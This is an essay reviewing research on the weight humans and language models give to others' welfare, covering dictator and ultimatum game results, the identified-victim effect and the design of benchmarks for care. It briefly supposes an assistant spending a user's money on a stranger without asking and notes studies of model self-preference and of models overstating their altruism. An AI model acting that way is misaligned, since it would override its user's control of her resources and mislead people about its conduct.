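Suppose helping takes 3 units of utility from the helper and gives someone else 10. Stanley and colleagues found that w, the weight people put on another person's benefit, is about 1/9 for strangers. At that weight, helping has a utility of 10/9 − 3 ≈ −1.9, so the helper refuses. At w = 1 the utility is 7, so the helper agrees. The helper switches from refusing to agreeing at w = 0.3. A machine that faced a thousand such decisions would produce a net gain of 7,000 units a day at w = 1 and nothing at w = 1/9.

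A person who helps gives up time, money or effort, but it is less clear what a machine gives up. When it answers a question, the company that runs it pays for electricity and computing time, the user waits, and other users may have to wait longer. If the machine itself loses nothing, its cost in the basic formula is zero and any positive w is enough to make it help. How it weighs the people who gain against those who lose time or money then matters most.

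Suppose an assistant manages Ana's money and could spend 3 units of it to benefit Ben by 10. An assistant that counts Ana and Ben equally will spend it, while one that applies Ana's own w of 1/9 won't. Ana could fairly object if the assistant spent the money without asking, even if she agreed that Ben needed it more. Dictator games measure what people will give up themselves, so they are a poor guide to what a machine should give away on someone's behalf.

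### Where the weight should come from

Copying human weights is practical because developers can estimate them from choices and people already know roughly what to expect from one another. Schwarting and colleagues want self-driving cars to behave predictably because the cars can't explain themselves to other drivers. A car that trades off delays much as people do should be easier to anticipate. Copying also spares developers from imposing their own ethics on everyone else.

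*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this view because it measures a language model's alignment by its distance from human norms. The models played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and neither gets anything unless the other accepts. Here, players had up to five rounds to agree. Yadav and colleagues gave each model a greedy, fair or selfless outlook and, drawing on earlier research, expected greedy proposers to keep at least 70%, fair ones 50% and selfless ones at most 30%. By this measure, a greedy agent that keeps 60% is misaligned by 10 points, even though the other player is better off. This scoring makes sense for a simulation of greedy people but is a bad way to judge a machine that is supposed to care about the other player.

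Anyone who wants to copy human weights has to say which ones. In Tusche and Hutcherson's experiment, a one-sentence instruction raised the average w from 0.12 to 1.59. One justification for the usual low weight on strangers is that people have needs of their own and limited means to meet them, which may not be true of machines. A machine can also be predictable without being like a person. For example, a car that always follows a published rule about when to give way may be easier to anticipate than one that imitates the average driver.

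A second proposal is to copy how people infer others' needs but to use a separate ethical argument to decide how much weight those needs get. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes something similar. Its machines would learn human preferences mainly from behaviour, but their designers would make satisfying those preferences their only objective. The case for this division is that guesses about what someone wants can be tested, so human ways of guessing are worth copying where they prove accurate. No test can settle how much a stranger's gain should count. Predicting people also doesn't produce concern for them. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which agents that learned to predict their partners but gave no weight to their partners' payoffs did not start to cooperate.

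However, inference and weight are harder to separate than this suggests. If a man gives up his seat on a train, a machine meant to serve him has to work out whether he likes standing or cares about the woman who sat down. To learn what he wants for himself, it has to estimate w, the weight he gives her welfare. Human inference also has faults that a machine could inherit, such as the tendency to read a refusal as indifference when helping was harder than it looked. And the proposal doesn't settle what the ethical argument should conclude, which people disagree about most.

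Some researchers think that machines should aim above human care. In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, Doctor, Witkowski, Solomonova and colleagues (2022) use the bodhisattva vow, a Buddhist commitment to seek awakening for the sake of all sentient life, as a design principle. In their view, care drives intelligence, so a machine that cares about more beings is also on the way to becoming more capable. The ethical case for aiming higher doesn't depend on this claim. Few people would argue that pain matters less because the sufferer is far away, unnamed or one of many. Fatigue and limited attention may keep people from responding in proportion to the suffering, but a machine may not have those limits.

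Russell illustrates a problem with impartial machines by imagining a household robot that leaves its owner to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need help more urgently. Nobody would buy such a robot, so it wouldn't help anyone in Somalia either. A high weight on others' welfare also makes mistakes more harmful. Suppose the machine estimates that an action will harm Ana by 3 and benefit Ben by 10, but the true benefit is only 2. At w = 1 it acts, leaving them worse off by 1 in total, whereas at w = 1/9 it does nothing. A defender of impartial care could reply that caring about everyone doesn't entitle a machine to act without permission, and that the machine could tell Ana about Ben's need and let her decide. But designers would still need a formula, because the vow doesn't specify how to weigh a person against an insect, or a thousand small benefits against one large one.

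*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues instead that a system serving in a particular role should follow the ideals appropriate to that role, and that a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideals of a good assistant. An accountant who sends a client's money to famine relief has broken the rules of the job, however great the need. This approach also avoids a difficulty with w, since an assistant with no reward of its own has nothing to compare with another person's. The paper adds that developers already do something similar, because the people they pay to compare a model's answers mostly apply standards that suit the task rather than report what they would want as users.

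Assistants may have some self-interest. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models that had been told which model they were tended to pair their own names with positive words. That is very different from taking resources from other people, but it is a reason to test whether assistants are self-interested. An assistant's role also doesn't fully determine how it should weigh other people's interests. If a user asks for help with a letter that would make the user gain 3 and a tenant lose 10, loyalty to the user favours writing it. A good assistant might refuse, but explaining why requires some view of how much the tenant's loss counts.

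A machine's role seems the best guide to whose money and time it may spend. The role is less useful as a guide when it is to divide help among strangers, as when a charity has a machine rank applications. The machine then has to weigh people against one another, and giving them equal weight is easier to justify than copying what donors usually do.

### What language models give

Researchers can't look up a language model's w directly, so they have run models through the same games as people. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) asked eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to divide $10 between themselves and another participant. They used ten wordings and repeated each ten times. Most models usually split the money equally, and some often gave away more than half, whereas people give about 28% on average. In *Understanding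 the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similar behavior in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. It gave away 46.4% by default, 49.1% when the prompt described it as generous and 22.1% when the prompt described it as selfish.

These percentages aren't estimates of w. The basic formula favours keeping everything or giving everything away at almost any w, as it did with the ten tokens that two people had to divide. An equal split therefore has to come from something else, such as inequality aversion or a rule. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes one such account of human dictators, in which people share because departing from the norm of an equal split causes them psychological discomfort. A model may also answer "half" because its training made that answer likely. And because no money changes hands,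 the model loses nothing by being generous.

To find the source of the generosity inside the model, Zhang and colleagues compared its internal activity under the generous and selfish prompts. They picked out the features that differed most and strengthened or weakened them while the model answered a neutral prompt. This changed its behaviour in other games too. In a game where an investor has to trust a partner to return some of the money, the model invested 16.4% normally, 43.2% when the researchers pushed its activity in the generous direction and 2.8% when they pushed it in the opposite direction. Its answers to three reasoning puzzles hardly changed. So the model seems to have a fairly general setting for generosity that isn't tied to the wording of one game. But the researchers found this setting by telling the model to act generously or selfishly, so it may affect which character the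 model plays more than what the model values.

The pattern is less uniform across newer models. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 150 queries per condition. They adapted the instructions from an experiment in Northeast India, with stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees. DeepSeek-R1 almost always gave nothing in the dictator game. In the ultimatum game, four models consistently offered more than people had, two consistently offered less, and the other four offered more or less depending on the stake.

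People usually offer more in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse, than in the dictator game. Five of the ten models Polachek and colleagues tested did the reverse. This makes them poor stand-ins for people in an experiment, but it may not be a fault in a machine meant to care, since a recipient who can't refuse depends more on the other player's generosity. When the researchers added a sentence telling the models to behave like humans, seven offered more, although most of the ten were already more generous than people.

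How much a model gives also depends on whose money it is. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models propose splits in the ultimatum game, either for themselves or as advisers to a person. With $10 at stake and a person on the other side, Llama 3.3 70B offered about 80% when it played for itself, but advised a human player to offer about 25% (both figures come from a regression fitted to its answers). DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 mini and a smaller Llama model also offered less on average when advising someone. This difference is reasonable, because an adviser should be careful with a client's money. But it means a model's generosity with its own imaginary money doesn't predict what it will do with a user's real money.

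### Named children and large numbers

*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) tested 16 models for the identified-victim effect in March and April 2026. Each model read about either one named person with a short life story or millions of people in need, then decided how much of an imaginary $5 to donate. The table gives the average donations from six of the models.

| Model | One named person | Statistics |
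|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 |

The averages combine answers to several questions. Some prompts asked what the model would donate and others what a typical person should donate, and a model could reasonably answer these differently. Even so, two models from the same company differed sharply. GPT-5.2 gave more in response to the statistics, while GPT-OSS-120B gave much more to the named person.

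Across all 16 models, the difference was 0.22 standard deviations. That is about twice the effect in Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis of people, and Maier and colleagues found virtually no effect in people. Models may have learned the effect from the many texts that describe it, and some of Raiyan's prompts used the name Rokia, from the original experiment. If so, a benchmark based on that experiment would reward a model for reproducing a famous result that people may not show.

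Without instructions about how to reason, models gave 17 cents more to a named person than to people described by statistics. Prompting them to think step by step widened the gap to 42 cents. When prompted to consider lives saved per dollar, they instead gave 8 cents more to the people described by statistics. Thinking for longer therefore doesn't make a model more impartial unless the prompt specifies what to think about.

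Explaining the effect to the models did not help either. It left gifts to the named person unchanged and cut gifts to the others by about 18 cents. Raiyan likens this to what Small and colleagues found in people, but in that study the lesson mainly reduced gifts to the named child.

### Whether models do what they claim

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared 24 models' ratings of their own altruism with their choices. The models, which included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, rated themselves on a questionnaire and then made forced choices in 17 situations, such as whether to relax on a free Saturday or help a neighbour move. On a scale from 0 to 100%, they rated their altruism at 77.5% on average but chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time.

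Andric concludes that models overestimate their altruism, but the two percentages measure different things. An average rating of 5.65 out of 7 rescales to 77.5%, but a model that agrees fairly strongly with statements about kindness hasn't predicted that it will make the kind choice 77.5% of the time. The prompts also asked for advice to a friend, such as whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help. An adviser who cares about both people might well say to wait. Andric acknowledges that this framing measures what models recommend to others.

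Models' self-reported altruism had a correlation of 0.36 with how altruistically they chose, but with only 24 models the 95% interval ran from −0.04 to 0.66. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) matched questionnaire statements more closely to situations and found that self-reports predicted behaviour poorly. It adds that a mismatch doesn't always make the self-report wrong. For example, a model may generally favour considering the other person's view but advise against it when that view is harmful. Developers who want to know how a model will treat people should therefore watch what it does.

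### What a test of care could measure

The simplest benchmark is agreement with human judgements. Matching people is a success on questions they are well placed to answer, such as whether a remark would hurt or whether someone who says "I'm fine" wants to be left alone, but a failure where they share a bias.

Blame is a likely example of a human bias that a model could copy. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) has language models divide money among requests for aid. With a neutral prompt, the models gave people whose hardship had a structural cause a median of $165 more than people who had caused their own. The gap grew to $280 when the prompt asked the models to favour whoever would benefit most. The cause of someone's hardship is relevant to that goal only if it affects how much good the money would do. Many human donors also give less to people they blame, so a model could agree closely with donors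 and still fail to favour those who would benefit most. Using only cases where nearly everyone agrees would remove some disputes, but it wouldn't remove a bias that nearly everyone has.

Researchers could also ask the people who received the help. Outsiders are a poor substitute, since their ratings of supportive messages agreed only weakly with those of the people seeking support. But recipients may prefer help that does them little good. Suppose one tutor gives students the answers and another gives hints. On the day, students rate the first tutor 9 out of 10 and the second 6, but a week later the first tutor's students can solve only 4 of 10 problems on their own, while the second's can solve 7. A benchmark that used only the first ratings would favour the tutor who taught less. Asking recipients again later and testing what they can now do would reveal this. Recipients' ratings also leave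 out the effects on other people, such as the tenant who receives the letter.

Human performance is best treated as a baseline for how much a machine's help benefits recipients. A machine does well if its help is as useful as a good friend's. If the human helpers were hurried or unskilled, matching them is a low standard, and a machine that does better shouldn't be marked down for helping differently.

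A test of care should also include people who don't want help, but it can't score only restraint, because a machine that never helps anyone would get full marks. Suppose that, out of 100 people, help is worth 5 units to each of the 60 who want it and −4 to each of the 40 who find it annoying. A machine that always helps produces 300 − 160 = 140 units, and one that never helps produces none. If asking first takes 0.5 units of each person's time, a machine that asks and helps only those who say yes produces 300 − 50 = 250. If 95 of the 100 wanted help, asking would produce 425 and helping straight away 455. The best policy therefore depends on how common unwanted help would be, and a benchmark with an unrealistic mix of cases could train machines to pester people with questions or to ignore them.

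Human helping is worth matching if people are good at noticing when someone wants to be left alone. But people can also be too cautious. In Kumar and Steyvers's block game, helpers often passed on their first turn. A machine that copied them would sometimes hold back when it could do something useful whatever the other player wanted.

Finally, a caring machine's decisions shouldn't depend on irrelevant details. In Einwiller and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin". That difference would be unjustified even if people showed it too. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reason before answering gave more in the dictator game after the experimenters induced sadness, a shift the researchers count as human-like. This is a success if the goal is to simulate people, but a failure if the goal is to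 decide who gets help, because the recipient's need doesn't depend on the giver's mood.

Stability alone is too easy to achieve. Two of the models Raiyan tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B Instruct, gave the full $5 in every version of the named-person test. A good benchmark would also change things that ought to matter and check that the machine responds. The number of people in need isn't the best thing to change, because it needn't affect how much good $5 does. But a larger number is no reason to give less, and the average gift across Raiyan's models fell from $3.29 for one victim to $2.38 for three million. A more informative test would keep the cost the same and change how many people the money saves. People often respond weakly to that number, so a machine that matched them would fail this test.

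The machine's job determines which details are irrelevant. If a prompt changes "my daughter" to "a girl in another country", an assistant that helps a parent plan the family budget should probably change its advice, but a machine that allocates emergency aid should not. Designers therefore have to decide what a machine should aim for before they can write a test for whether its decisions are stable.
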